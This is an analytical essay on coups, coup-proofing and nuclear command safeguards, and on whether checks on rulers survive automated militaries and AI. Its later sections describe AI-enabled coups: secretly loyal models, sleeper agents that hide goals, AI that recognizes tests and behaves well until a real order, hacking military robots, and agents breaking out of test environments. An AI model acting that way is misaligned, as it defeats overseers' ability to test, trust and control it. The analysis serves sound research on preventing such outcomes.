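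Naunihal Singh explained in *Seizing Power* (2014) why so many coup attempts succeed. He interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for about 300 hours and assembled data on 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. He argues that most soldiers in a coup care more about ending up on the winning side and not having to shoot their comrades than about which side they prefer, so they try to guess what the other soldiers will do. Plotters win by "making a fact", or convincing everyone that they have already won. This is why they hurry to the radio station, even when it has no military value.

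If Singh is right, a small force can defeat a much larger one, and rank matters because senior officers can more easily appear to be in charge. In his data, coups led from the top of the army succeeded about two-thirds of the time, those led by middle-ranking officers about 40%, and those from the lower ranks less than 30%. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that high-ranking officers are also the largest group of coup leaders.

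The Soviet coup of August 1991 shows that high rank is not always enough to make soldiers obey. Soldiers, like citizens deciding whether to resist a ruler, watch for signs of what everyone else expects. The plotters included the defense minister and the head of the KGB, but their nominal leader's hands shook at a televised press conference, and the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin standing on a tank and defying them. The coup collapsed within three days.

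That offers an easy way to make an enforcer safer. If many independent channels could reach its personnel at once, a commander would find it harder to persuade them that he had already won. But those channels would have to keep working during an attack by a real defector, who would also want to convince the personnel that resistance was useless.

### Rival forces and what they cost

In Niger on 29 August 2026, mutinous soldiers attacked the presidential palace and other sites in the capital. The presidential guard drove them off and, with Russian help, retook an air base, according to diplomatic and security sources cited in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026). Three years earlier, members of the same guard had overthrown the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. Their commander took his place, according to Modern Ghana's *Africa coups*.

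A force of this kind is a common form of coup-proofing, the measures rulers take to make a coup harder. In a 2018 article, Erica De Bruin tested whether it works, using data on the security forces of 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. She found that coups were more likely to fail where the ruler had forces outside the regular army's command, such as presidential guards, militarized police or militias. These forces have their own reasons to resist a takeover, and their resistance makes it harder for plotters to convince others that they are winning. But creating a new force of this kind raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year. Regular officers resent losing money and status to a rival force, and may attempt a coup before it grows too strong.

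Jonathan Powell found in 2012 that coup-proofing of this sort reduced coup attempts as well as successes. The two results are compatible if rival forces provoke the army when new but deter it once established, in which case a ruler would be most at risk in the year he created them.

De Bruin also warns, in a later book, that rival forces can turn a coup into a civil war. In Sudan, for example, Omar al-Bashir built up a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from his own army. In 2019, the two forces removed him together. They have been fighting each other since April 2023, and the war had killed tens of thousands of people by the end of 2025.

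Coup-proofing also makes armies worse at fighting. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt (2011) studied battles in wars between states from 1967 to 1999 and compared how many soldiers each side lost. The more a country had divided its ground forces into rival organizations, relative to its opponent, the more soldiers it lost for each one the enemy lost. Units that a ruler has set against one another train separately and communicate badly, which helps protect him from a coup but makes it harder for them to fight together.

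Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) shows the same thing within a single war. In the early years of the Iran-Iraq War, Saddam Hussein promoted officers for loyalty, restricted training and made commanders refer decisions to Baghdad. Iraq fought poorly despite having better equipment. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam relaxed many of these restrictions, and in April 1988 well-rehearsed Iraqi troops took it back in less than two days. Iraq had the same leader and the same enemy throughout, so the change in how Saddam managed the army is a good explanation for the change in results. The case also fits McMahon and Slantchev's model, since he gave his officers more freedom when the survival of the state was in doubt.

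A government can avoid all this by having no army. Costa Rica abolished its army in December 1948, after a short civil war, and no coup has succeeded there since, though the minister in charge of the remaining security forces attempted one in April 1949 by seizing two barracks. Exiles invaded from Nicaragua in December 1948 and again in 1955. During the second invasion, the Organization of American States took Costa Rica's side and the United States sold it four fighter planes for a dollar each. So Costa Rica managed without an army partly by relying on other countries for protection.

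### Nuclear weapons: always and never

The commanders of a nuclear force face an extreme version of the enforcer's problem. Their weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, even during an attack, and must never work otherwise. Feaver called this the "always/never" problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a history of how American civilians have tried to control nuclear weapons. Almost every precaution against accidental or unauthorized use also makes it harder to ensure that the weapons will work when ordered.

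At first, a civilian agency kept the nuclear parts of the bombs away from the armed forces. During the 1950s, American leaders came to fear an attack that would leave no time to hand the parts over, and they gradually gave custody to the military. Eisenhower authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. Feaver describes this as a shift from assertive control, in which civilians hold the means to prevent misuse, to delegative control, in which they trust the officers.

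In December 1960, members of Congress visiting NATO bases found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with a lone young sentry to stop the pilots from taking off. In 1962, Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe. An officer cannot use a locked weapon until a superior sends him the code. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses, and even a thief allowed ten tries at a six-digit code would have only one chance in 100,000 of guessing it.

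The two-person rule deals with people who do have access. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls, and each of the two must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground control center for land-based missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second control center normally has to send the same command. If one officer in a thousand would take part in an unauthorized launch, and the schedule pairs officers at random, about one pair in a million would consist of two such people. The rule protects much less if conspirators can choose their partners.

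Unlike most coup-proofing of armies, these measures restrain the people who hold the weapons without weakening the weapons. They have worked well enough that no unauthorized nuclear launch is known to have occurred, but they may have been less reliable than that record suggests. In 2007, an American crew mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them to Louisiana, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the unlock code for its land-based missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch, though the Air Force has denied this.

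The American navy long refused coded locks on its submarines because a submerged crew might not receive the code during a war. Until the late 1990s, the officers of a missile submarine could have launched its missiles without an outside code if enough of them had agreed. Civilians had decided, in effect, that being able to launch when ordered mattered more on submarines than preventing an unauthorized launch. An enforcer's designers would face the same choice for any unit that might lose contact with headquarters, including one sent to intercept a fleet of space probes.

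The locks also protect the chain of command only from the people below. In the United States, the president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. His superiors needed officers who would turn their keys without first asking whether anyone had checked the order.

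A coded lock also works for anyone who has the codes, whether a lawful commander or a usurper. During the Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters cut Mikhail Gorbachev off from the communications he needed to control nuclear weapons. The defense minister, one of the plotters, had one of the two other sets of equipment. An enforcer could require several people at the top to agree, as with the nine keyholders, but nuclear states have mostly avoided this because they might have only minutes to respond to an attack. The enforcer would have time for this wherever a forbidden move takes days or weeks to prepare in the open.

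### An enforcer with no outside enemy

With $E = 0$, the condition for loyalty in McMahon and Slantchev's model becomes

$$b + c \;\geq\; \frac{S}{S+1}.$$

Under the model's illustrative values, the largest army that would stay loyal is only about 1.2 times as strong as the forces guarding the ruler. An enforcer 99 times as strong as everyone who could resist it would win a coup 99% of the time. It would stay loyal only if its officers valued serving almost as much as ruling, or found the thought of a coup almost unbearable.

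An enforcer of a long reflection would still have some opponents who want to make forbidden moves. A hidden superintelligence project would threaten whoever was in power, so fear of one might keep the enforcer's officers loyal for a time. But this fear would fade as they shut such projects down. After a long quiet period, the officers would also know much more than anyone else about how much danger remained. McMahon and Slantchev predict that coups become more likely the longer a peace lasts, because without a war, political and military leaders can go on disagreeing about the threat. Officers who told their overseers that secret projects were everywhere could get an arsenal suited to a strong enemy while knowing that the real enemy was weak.

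Coup-proofing is less of a handicap against weak opponents. An enforcer that only had to shut down a few laboratories could put up with rival units, slow communications and commanders who must ask permission for everything. But it is hard to know how much inefficiency is safe. Saddam Hussein learned from lost battles that his army was fighting badly, and he had time to change it. An enforcer that had never faced a serious defector might discover its weaknesses only when it failed to stop one.

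The loyalty that Meng and Paine found among victorious rebels would not last either. It depends on commanders who fought a long war together, and they would all be dead within the first century of the reflection. Their successors might inherit their offices and weapons without having the same reasons to trust one another.

There would also be no outside help against usurpers, just as there would be none for citizens who resisted the enforcer, and usurpers would not have to fear foreign retaliation. An American president who ordered an unprovoked nuclear attack on Russia would have to expect Russian missiles in return, but someone who gained control of the only such force in the world would not face that threat.

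## Do the checks survive when force and work are automated?

Someone who captured the only strong force in the world would still need crews to operate its weapons, technicians to repair them, and other people to grow the food and pay the taxes that supported them all. Hume relied on this dependence when he said that even a sultan had to lead his guards by their opinion, and most answers to the guardian's dilemma do too. They count on soldiers who can refuse an order, workers who can stop work, taxpayers who can withhold money, or rivals strong enough to fight back. Advanced AI could weaken all four checks.

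### Soldiers who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. They consider what would happen to this check if AI surpassed the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. A leader with an automated army would not need to win over any soldiers.

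The simplest danger is AI that openly obeys one person. Suppose a military rushes to buy robots during an international crisis. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority when they conflict. The robots may then carry out some illegal orders, even though nobody was planning a coup when the military bought them.

AI could also be secretly loyal. The head of an AI company might replace his engineers with obedient AI and tell it to make the next generation loyal to him. Each generation could pass this loyalty on until it reached the systems the military buys, and the military's tests would come too late to catch the tampering. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. But Davidson and his co-authors say that such deception is now easy to discover, and that it would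 be very hard to tamper with a prominent system today without colleagues noticing.

Finally, a few executives or officials might keep the best AI for themselves. They could use it to hack the army's robots, or to design and build a private army in factories with no employees who might report it. They might not even need robots if most officers took advice from the same AI system, because they could hack it and tell all of them at once that the coup had already succeeded. Singh found that this belief decides many coups, and plotters have usually needed a radio station to spread it.

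Automation also makes soldiers more alike. Suppose a plot needs twenty units and a single refusal would expose it. If each human unit has an independent 10% chance of refusing, all twenty go along with the plot only 12% of the time. If all twenty run the same AI, which has a 10% chance of refusing, the plot goes ahead 90% of the time. But uniformity would be an advantage if the AI were reliable. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. A plotter can search a human army for a few disloyal ones, but he would find none if every unit ran the same loyal AI.

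### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade security or insert secret loyalties. They also want to divide control of military AI. Human officers could each command a small group of robots, or large operations could need approval from several people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. More tentatively, they suggest barring robots from firing on citizens at home, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. Outside auditors would examine the models, their training data and the code, and the robots would have off-switches that do not depend on the AI's own judgment.

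Machines have one clear advantage over Plato's guardians. Developers could put an AI through thousands of simulated coups before giving it power, but nobody can see how a person behaves with supreme power until he has it. If the AI refused every time in 3,000 realistic tests, developers could be about 95% confident that it would fail less than 0.1% of the time in similar situations.

However, a plotter can choose his situation. If an AI accepted an illegal order 0.1% of the time, he would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts to justify one. A secretly loyal AI might also recognize the tests and behave well until the real order came, as an ambitious candidate in Plato's school might have done.

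It is also unclear what the machines should do when people disagree about the law. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal. To prevent a coup, autonomous robots would sometimes have to refuse an order that their commander insisted was lawful. During a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may give opposite orders, each claiming the law's support. Robots enforcing a long reflection would have an even harder job, because their central rule would ban irreversible moves. Whoever told them what counted as irreversible would control much of what they did.

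Davidson and his co-authors also recommend buying military AI from several independent projects. Suppose three suppliers each provide a third of the robots, and each has an independent 10% chance of having corrupted its systems. If a coup needs all the robots, the chance that one is possible is 0.1%, compared with 10% for a single supplier. But if a third of the robots would be enough, the chance is 27%. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal robots would fight the disloyal ones. Robots could start resisting immediately, without waiting to see which side was winning, but then a false alarm might make them fight one another.

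Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that a powerful leader might remove the safeguards, but reply that he could not change some of them alone, such as the terms of a contract with an AI company. A leader who controlled military purchasing could, however, look for a company with more convenient terms. They also think many usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they already had an easy way to take power. This is a good reason to put safeguards in place early.

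The machines could also be dangerous. The European Commission has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that broke out of their test environments and into other companies' systems. An enforcer might therefore have to watch its machines as well as its officers.

### Workers who can stop

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that labor gives ordinary people leverage because nobody can take it from them. A ruler who locks workers up still doesn't get their work. People who want to run a huge company or invade a country need the cooperation of many others, some of whom may refuse. AI would let a rich person turn money into labor much more easily, by paying for computing power to run more copies of the AI.

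Hadshar imagines a United States that still holds elections. Parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Most voters have no job, so they support whoever offers the best government payments. Meanwhile, a small group decides the country's foreign policy and investments and shapes what people believe. The voters accept this because they are getting richer.

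Qureshi asked why people would give up political rights that took decades to win. Hadshar expects Americans to keep the vote but to find that it decides less and less. She agrees that nearly everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, which ought to unite them against it. But change might come too fast for their institutions, other crises might distract them, and they might not notice what was happening.

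Her story is an illustration, and it leaves out some likely resistance. A party that lost elections because of biased AI would have a strong reason to use a different company's system. But the story exposes a weakness in Fearon's theory that elections help citizens resist together. Citizens can treat a canceled election as a signal to revolt at the same time, but they get no such signal when an election takes place on schedule and changes little.

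Strikes would also lose much of their power once AI could replace the strikers, but this might not happen gradually. As long as a few essential jobs still need people, those people can stop everything. But so few people would be cheaper to buy off. Paying 10 million workers $100,000 each to stay on the job would cost $1 trillion. If only 10,000 technicians were essential, a ruler could pay each of them $10 million for a tenth of that.

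A ruler's closest supporters would face the same problem. In Myerson's model, a leader keeps his promises to his captains because he will need them when the next challenger arrives. Davidson and his co-authors point out that after an AI-enabled coup, a leader could replace even his allies with loyal machines. Captains who foresaw this would have good reason to refuse to help, but they would have to refuse before the machines could replace them.

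### Taxpayers who can withhold

Olson's stationary bandit looks after his subjects because he lives on a share of what they produce. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence. They write, in a passage quoted by Goldstein and Salib, that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". They accept that taxing AI could keep people from starving, but they think AI systems would make a growing share of economic decisions and markets might increasingly serve those systems instead of people.

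Goldstein and Salib reply that the state can give people as much purchasing power as voters demand. People would then remain the main buyers, and businesses would still produce what their customers wanted. Voters would easily agree on such payments if AI had taken jobs from most of them.

Goldstein and Salib also think the comparison with oil states fails. The economist Hazem Beblawi used the term "rentier state" for one that lives mainly on income from abroad and needs only a few of its people to collect it. Typically, the state owns the oil. If citizens owned the AI, the state would have to tax them, and they could refuse to pay or threaten to shut their systems down, much as workers can strike today. Goldstein and Salib say it makes little difference that the tax falls on capital instead of labor.

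Whether people or AI do the work may make a large difference when the state is willing to use force, because a ruler can seize a data center and keep it running. Suppose citizens produce 100 and the state taxes 40. If people worked half as well under compulsion and guarding them cost 20, enslaving them would bring the ruler 30, less than the tax. But if seized AI still produced 90 and guarding it cost 5, the ruler would get 85. Owning AI therefore protects citizens only if they can make it useless to a ruler who seizes it, perhaps with locks that let it run only with their consent, or if soldiers refuse to seize it.

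Goldstein and Salib describe four possibilities for who owns the AI, and a ruler with an automated army could threaten people's position differently in each.

| Who owns the AI | Whose cooperation the state needs | What an automated army could do |
|---|---|---|
| The government owns one dominant AGI | Very few people's | Protect the ruler's income from everyone else |
| A handful of competing companies | The companies' | Seize a few large sites |
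| Very many people, who own cheap and capable models | Much of the population's | Seize the models one by one, which would be slow and might provoke resistance |
| AI agents own themselves | The agents' | Threaten the agents, if the army is not on their side |

Broad ownership seems safest for citizens. In the last case, the agents would have leverage over the ruler, but citizens would benefit only if the agents' goals were similar to theirs.

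Goldstein and Salib think democracy can survive without broad ownership. If one private company owned all the AI, a majority could vote to take its wealth and share it out, and a leader who needed that majority's support would carry out the vote. They also mention Norway, whose government controls a great deal of oil wealth but remains responsive because it needs voters' consent and private companies' help.

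These are good replies as long as the leader has to accept election results. Norway was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and a Norwegian prime minister who lost an election and tried to stay would need soldiers and officials to cooperate. If machines did those jobs and obeyed the prime minister, the oil money would make staying easier. A dictator could seize the single AI company as easily as a majority could tax it. Goldstein and Salib's argument answers the worry about taxes taken alone, but it depends on the military check holding.

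They have two answers to the worry that people could no longer revolt. New weapons might be cheap enough for ordinary citizens to threaten the state, and the AI agents guarding the ruler might have goals of their own and bargain with him. Neither is very reassuring. Weapons that let a small group frighten a government with an automated army could be the "easy nukes" that Bostrom fears, and agents that bargained with a ruler might ask for things that harm everyone else.

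Human work might also keep some value. If computing power were scarce, it could be profitable to use AI for the most valuable tasks and hire people for the rest. Goldstein and Salib note that wages could even rise as AI improved, unless AI and people competed for the same scarce resources, such as energy. But even well-paid workers might have little leverage over a ruler, because in an economy that was mostly machines, a general strike might cost him only a small part of his income.

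### Rivals that can outgrow the rest

Rivals don't need a ruler's permission to resist him, but they do need to keep up. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores how a country might become dominant through economic growth, without attacking anyone. When all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can use its output to build more workers, which produce more output. Growth may then speed up as the economy gets larger. In Forethought's illustration, an economy that starts at size $Y_0$ reaches

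$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

after $t$ years. Its growth rate at any time is $kY$, so an economy that is 50% larger also grows 50% faster. With $k = 0.001$, economies of size 60 and 40 would start out growing at 6% and 4% a year. The larger one would have 69% of their combined output after ten years and 93% after sixteen. The formula gives it infinite output soon after that, so it can only describe a limited period.

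But countries that trade with one another grow together. If one country had 25% of world output and the other 75% belonged to a single trading bloc, the bloc would outgrow the country. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader therefore needs to start with more than half of output. According to *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), no country currently earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%. Forethought thinks the United States could reach about 70% if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain, whose share of the world economy grew eightfold. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

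The leader would also have to stop others from copying it, which Forethought considers the strongest objection. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology invented in other countries. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. Stopping such trade would take a large, coordinated effort and make the leader poorer in the short run. Forethought thinks a group that had seized power might make this effort, or an American-led alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries.

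Copying may become harder, though. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI did all the research, because no human would know the secrets. On this view, even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. This may be too confident, since rivals could still buy the leader's products and take them apart.

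Members of a dominant alliance would also have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the remaining 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Fear of being next might keep the first 51 from starting. But a shared ideology could reassure them, and if they all belonged to one country, its government could stop a group from breaking away.

A single company is less likely to outgrow the world, but Forethought does not rule it out. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, then more than half of the world's physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion. Its government would also have strong reasons to intervene. If the company acquired $1 trillion of machines that could double their own number every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought originally expected a doubling time closer to a year after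 AGI, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion after the same period, but has since said that faster doubling looks more plausible.

Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its economic argument, but rivals who saw one country pulling ahead would have military options. They would need to act before the leader took the resources of space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could make a temporary lead permanent.

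### Control of the way into space

The United States already has a large lead in reaching space. In 2025, it launched 3,720 payloads and China launched 371, according to CSIS's *A Match Made Under Heaven*. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) reports that SpaceX carries out 94% of American launches and launches nearly 80% of all payload sent into space. A government that used this lead to enforce a ban would therefore depend on a private firm, at least until it took control of the firm.

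In November 2026, Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter introduced a podcast in which Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, could raise the American share of launch capacity to around 99%. They also discuss whether the United States could use the interceptors planned for Golden Dome, its proposed missile defense system, to keep rivals out of space.

FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces these interceptors to Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s proposal to put missile-destroying vehicles in orbit. Each would carry its own sensors, so it could find its target without other satellites. The plan called for more launches than the United States could easily manage at the time. With cheap launches, a country could put up many more interceptors. A weapon able to destroy a rising missile could presumably also destroy a rocket carrying satellites or settlers.

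Such a system would be useful for a long reflection because it could stop almost anyone from claiming the galaxy too early, but it would also be dangerous because it could not stop the country that owned it from doing so.

Rivals could jam or hack the interceptors, blind them with ground-based lasers, or attack launch sites. They may also catch up in launch capacity. CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* (2026) notes that China first recovered an orbital-class rocket booster in the summer of 2026, and that a Chinese startup did the same weeks later. If the United States had 99% of launch capacity and everyone else then increased theirs tenfold, the American share would fall to about 91%, which is still a huge lead, but rivals would have ten times the capacity to replace satellites they had lost.

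Rivals wouldn't have to match the United States to restrain it. If Russia fired 1,000 nuclear warheads and interceptors stopped 95%, 50 would still arrive. A workshop summary by CGSR (2025), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, says that Golden Dome cannot fully protect the American homeland and that there is no political basis for trying to cancel out Russia's and China's nuclear deterrents. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to dominate space but refrain from using it. If he is right, rivals would be relying on American restraint as well as their own missiles.

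### Better monitoring and easier resistance

AI could also help people watch their rulers. Hadshar is enthusiastic about AI tools that let the public check facts and make forecasts. She wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have access to the best AI, so that the executive is not the only one able to understand what is going on.

Tools like these could help citizens enforce limits together. In the earlier example of a vague rule, each group had a 60% chance of recognizing a violation, and there was only a 17% chance that enough groups would recognize it for resistance to succeed. If good AI analysis raised each group's chance to 90%, the chance that enough groups would recognize it would rise to 93%. AI might also help groups find allies, plan a joint response and translate between languages.

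But all ten groups might rely on the same AI company, and one hidden bias could then mislead them all. The enforcer could also use AI to read their messages and identify the organizers. AI is therefore more likely to help citizens if they can still communicate privately and choose between independent systems.

Even when citizens all know that an enforcer has betrayed them, to stop it they still need something to withhold from it or force to use against it.

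### What each answer now requires

The table lists what would have to remain true for each approach to protect people from an enforcer with advanced AI. The last two rows cover narrow enforcement and military obedience, which could be combined with several of the others.

| Approach | What must stay true |
|---|---|
| Good guardians | The people who instruct the machines are trustworthy, as is every successor, and nobody else can change the instructions |
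| One undivided sovereign | A ruler who no longer needs his subjects still treats them better than a civil war would |
| A ruler's self-interest | His income depends on people's willing cooperation, and he gains less by seizing their property than by taxing it |
| Divided powers | Each body controls something the others need and cannot seize, copy or hack |
| Mutual vetoes | Every party can find and stop a forbidden project in time, and nobody grows strong enough to ignore the rest |
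| Citizens who resist together | They can see violations, talk privately and refuse something the ruler cannot replace |
| No guardian | No country or company gets far enough ahead to become one uninvited |
| A narrow enforcer | Someone outside it controls the force it needs and can refuse to supply it |
| An obedient army | Its machines refuse unlawful orders, even from someone with the right codes |

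Automation changes Hobbes's position the most. Popper and Hampton argued that a ruler depends on the people who obey him. A ruler whose machines fought, worked and repaired one another on his orders would not depend on people in this way. He would be closer to Hobbes's unlimited sovereign than any king has been.

Governments could prevent this by keeping people in a few essential positions. For example, robots might need a human crew's consent before using force, and people might have to operate the power supply. These requirements would slow the enforcer down, so countries that fear one another may be unwilling to adopt them unless their rivals do too. An enforcer much stronger than anyone it had to stop could better tolerate the delay, but its commanders would also find it easiest to remove the human crews, because no rival would be strong enough to stop them.

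## Is a captured enforcer worse than none?

If a ruler captured the enforcer, people might never get it back, because a ruler with an army of obedient machines would need very little from anyone. But without an enforcer, one reckless actor could end humanity's deliberation just as permanently. People deciding whether to build an enforcer have to compare the two dangers.

### A simple test

Let $p$ be the yearly chance of an irreversible disaster without an enforcer, and $s$ the share of that risk the enforcer would remove. Let $c$ be the yearly chance of capture. Finally, let $D$ be the loss from a disaster and $K$ the loss from capture, both compared with a completed reflection. Over a single year, the enforcer is worth having if

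$$s\,p\,D > c\,K.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk of disaster is 0.5%, an enforcer cuts it to 0.1%, and the yearly risk of the enforcer being captured is 0.2%. The enforcer then lowers the risk of disaster by 0.4 percentage points and adds a 0.2% risk of capture, so it is worth having unless capture is more than twice as bad as a disaster.

Over 500 years, the chance of escaping both dangers would be about 22% with this enforcer and 8% without it. The enforcer would nearly triple the chance of success, but failure would still be much more likely. A 90% chance of getting through 500 years would require a combined risk of about 0.02% a year, roughly a fourteenth of the risk with the enforcer in the example.

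The yearly test is also too favorable to the enforcer over long periods, because preventing a disaster early leaves more years in which someone could capture the enforcer. The last column of the table shows how many times worse capture could be than a disaster before people would be better off with no enforcer.

| Length of protection | Chance of escaping both dangers, no enforcer | The same, with an enforcer | How many times worse capture could be |
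|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.5% | 99.7% | 2.0 |
| 50 years | 78% | 86% | 1.9 |
| 500 years | 8% | 22% | 1.3 |
| 10,000 years | Almost none | Almost none | 1.0 |

Over 10,000 years, the enforcer in this example would mostly change how the deliberation ended, with capture causing two in three failures. It would still delay the end from an average of about 200 years to about 333, but the table doesn't count the extra years as a benefit.

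A weaker enforcer might be the better choice. Suppose it removed only half of the disaster risk but had a 0.05% yearly risk of capture. The two risks would again add up to 0.3%, so the chance of escaping both would be practically the same. But only one failure in six would be a capture, so anyone who thinks capture is worse than a disaster would prefer the weaker enforcer.

All of these figures assume that the risks stay constant. If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is right, new inventions could raise $p$, while $c$ might rise or fall as the enforcer ages.

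### How bad would capture be?

One of the disasters an enforcer is supposed to prevent is a company or government using superintelligence to rule everyone else. Someone who captured the enforcer would do much the same thing, so for that disaster $K$ and $D$ are about equal.

Capture is harder to compare with extinction, because some captors would be much worse than others. Suppose a completed reflection is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. If three captures in four led to a mediocre government worth 40 and the fourth led to a tyranny worth −200, capture would be worth −20 on average. Measured from 100, that loss is 1.2 times as large as the loss from extinction. If the tyranny were worth −1,000 instead, the loss would be 3.2 times as large. The answer therefore depends mostly on how terrible the worst captors would be, which is the hardest part to estimate.

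In a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. He also thought totalitarian governments were bad at noticing other dangers, because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But such governments can be very effective once they take a goal seriously, as Stalin's government did when it built an atomic bomb remarkably fast. A captured enforcer might therefore keep stopping its rivals' launches while missing a danger its rulers did not want to hear about.

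$K$ would also depend on how long the tyranny lasted. If it collapsed after fifty years and the ruler had not made an irreversible move, the survivors could resume the deliberation, and $K$ would be much smaller than if the tyranny were permanent.

### How long limits and tyrannies have lasted

Only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). If the risk were constant, a constitution would have a 3.6% chance of ending each year, 18 times the capture risk in the example.

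The rate changes with a constitution's age, though. In the University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007), Ginsburg says "there is a lot of infant mortality" among constitutions, so one that survives its early years has better prospects than the average suggests.

The end of a constitution is also a poor measure of capture. Sweden replaced its 1809 constitution in the 1970s without anyone seizing power. Conversely, the Soviet Union kept its 1936 constitution, with its guarantee of free speech, for four decades while imprisoning people for what they said.

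The reasons constitutions end may be more informative than how often they end. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007), an earlier working paper, treats ambitious executives as a principal threat and finds that wars and other crises destabilize constitutions. A world enforcer would still have ambitious executives, even though it would face no foreign wars.

Their book also finds that some design features substantially lower a constitution's risk of death, including being fairly easy to amend. Easy amendment would be risky for an enforcer, though, because a faction that captured it could use the procedure to remove the limits on its power.

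Tyrannies have often been short-lived too, but for reasons that are not reassuring. Caplan points out that Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Their successors softened the regimes because they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, even though Communist rule had been very secure while millions were starving.

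Caplan thinks the successors changed course largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian government could hide this by cutting off contact with the outside world, but it would then fall behind and might eventually be too weak to defend itself. A totalitarian world government would have neither problem, because there would be no other countries to compare it with or fall behind.

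This explanation fits the cases well, but there are very few of them. Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. Succession also seems to matter less for ordinary dictators. Anders Sandberg's analysis, cited in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age, which suggests that most lose power in other ways. Foreign invasion, the other cause Caplan emphasizes, could not remove the rulers of a world state.

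### How an institution could become nearly permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years.

1. The founders store their goals in minds instead of documents. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they think of a new technology, but an AI that had discussed many hard cases with the founders could judge new ones on their behalf.
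2. They keep many copies and correct errors by majority vote. If each of nine copies independently had a 1% chance of an error in a given bit of data, the majority would be wrong about once in 80 million times. Storing the copies far apart protects them from fires and earthquakes.
3. AI systems do all the work the institution needs, so it no longer depends on human supporters who might rebel or grow old.
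4. The institution guards against changes in its AI systems' goals. It often resets them to an earlier state that it has tested thoroughly. For an important decision, it can start several fresh copies, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their answers.
5. It watches everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength or escaping into unclaimed parts of space.

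Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about storing information and resisting outsiders are solid. They are less sure about keeping AI systems loyal, because nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI the intended goals, and they cannot rule out every way those goals might later change. But they point out that a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods, since it would have no competitors to keep up with. If it still feared change, it could halt philosophical and technological progress altogether.

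Having an AI watch every person would be affordable only if computing became much cheaper. Researchers estimated in 2022 that renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, one AI for each of eight billion people would cost roughly $700 trillion a year, about seven times world output. They note that the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. A 300-fold fall would cut the annual cost to about $2.3 trillion. They also think the institution would need far less surveillance than this.

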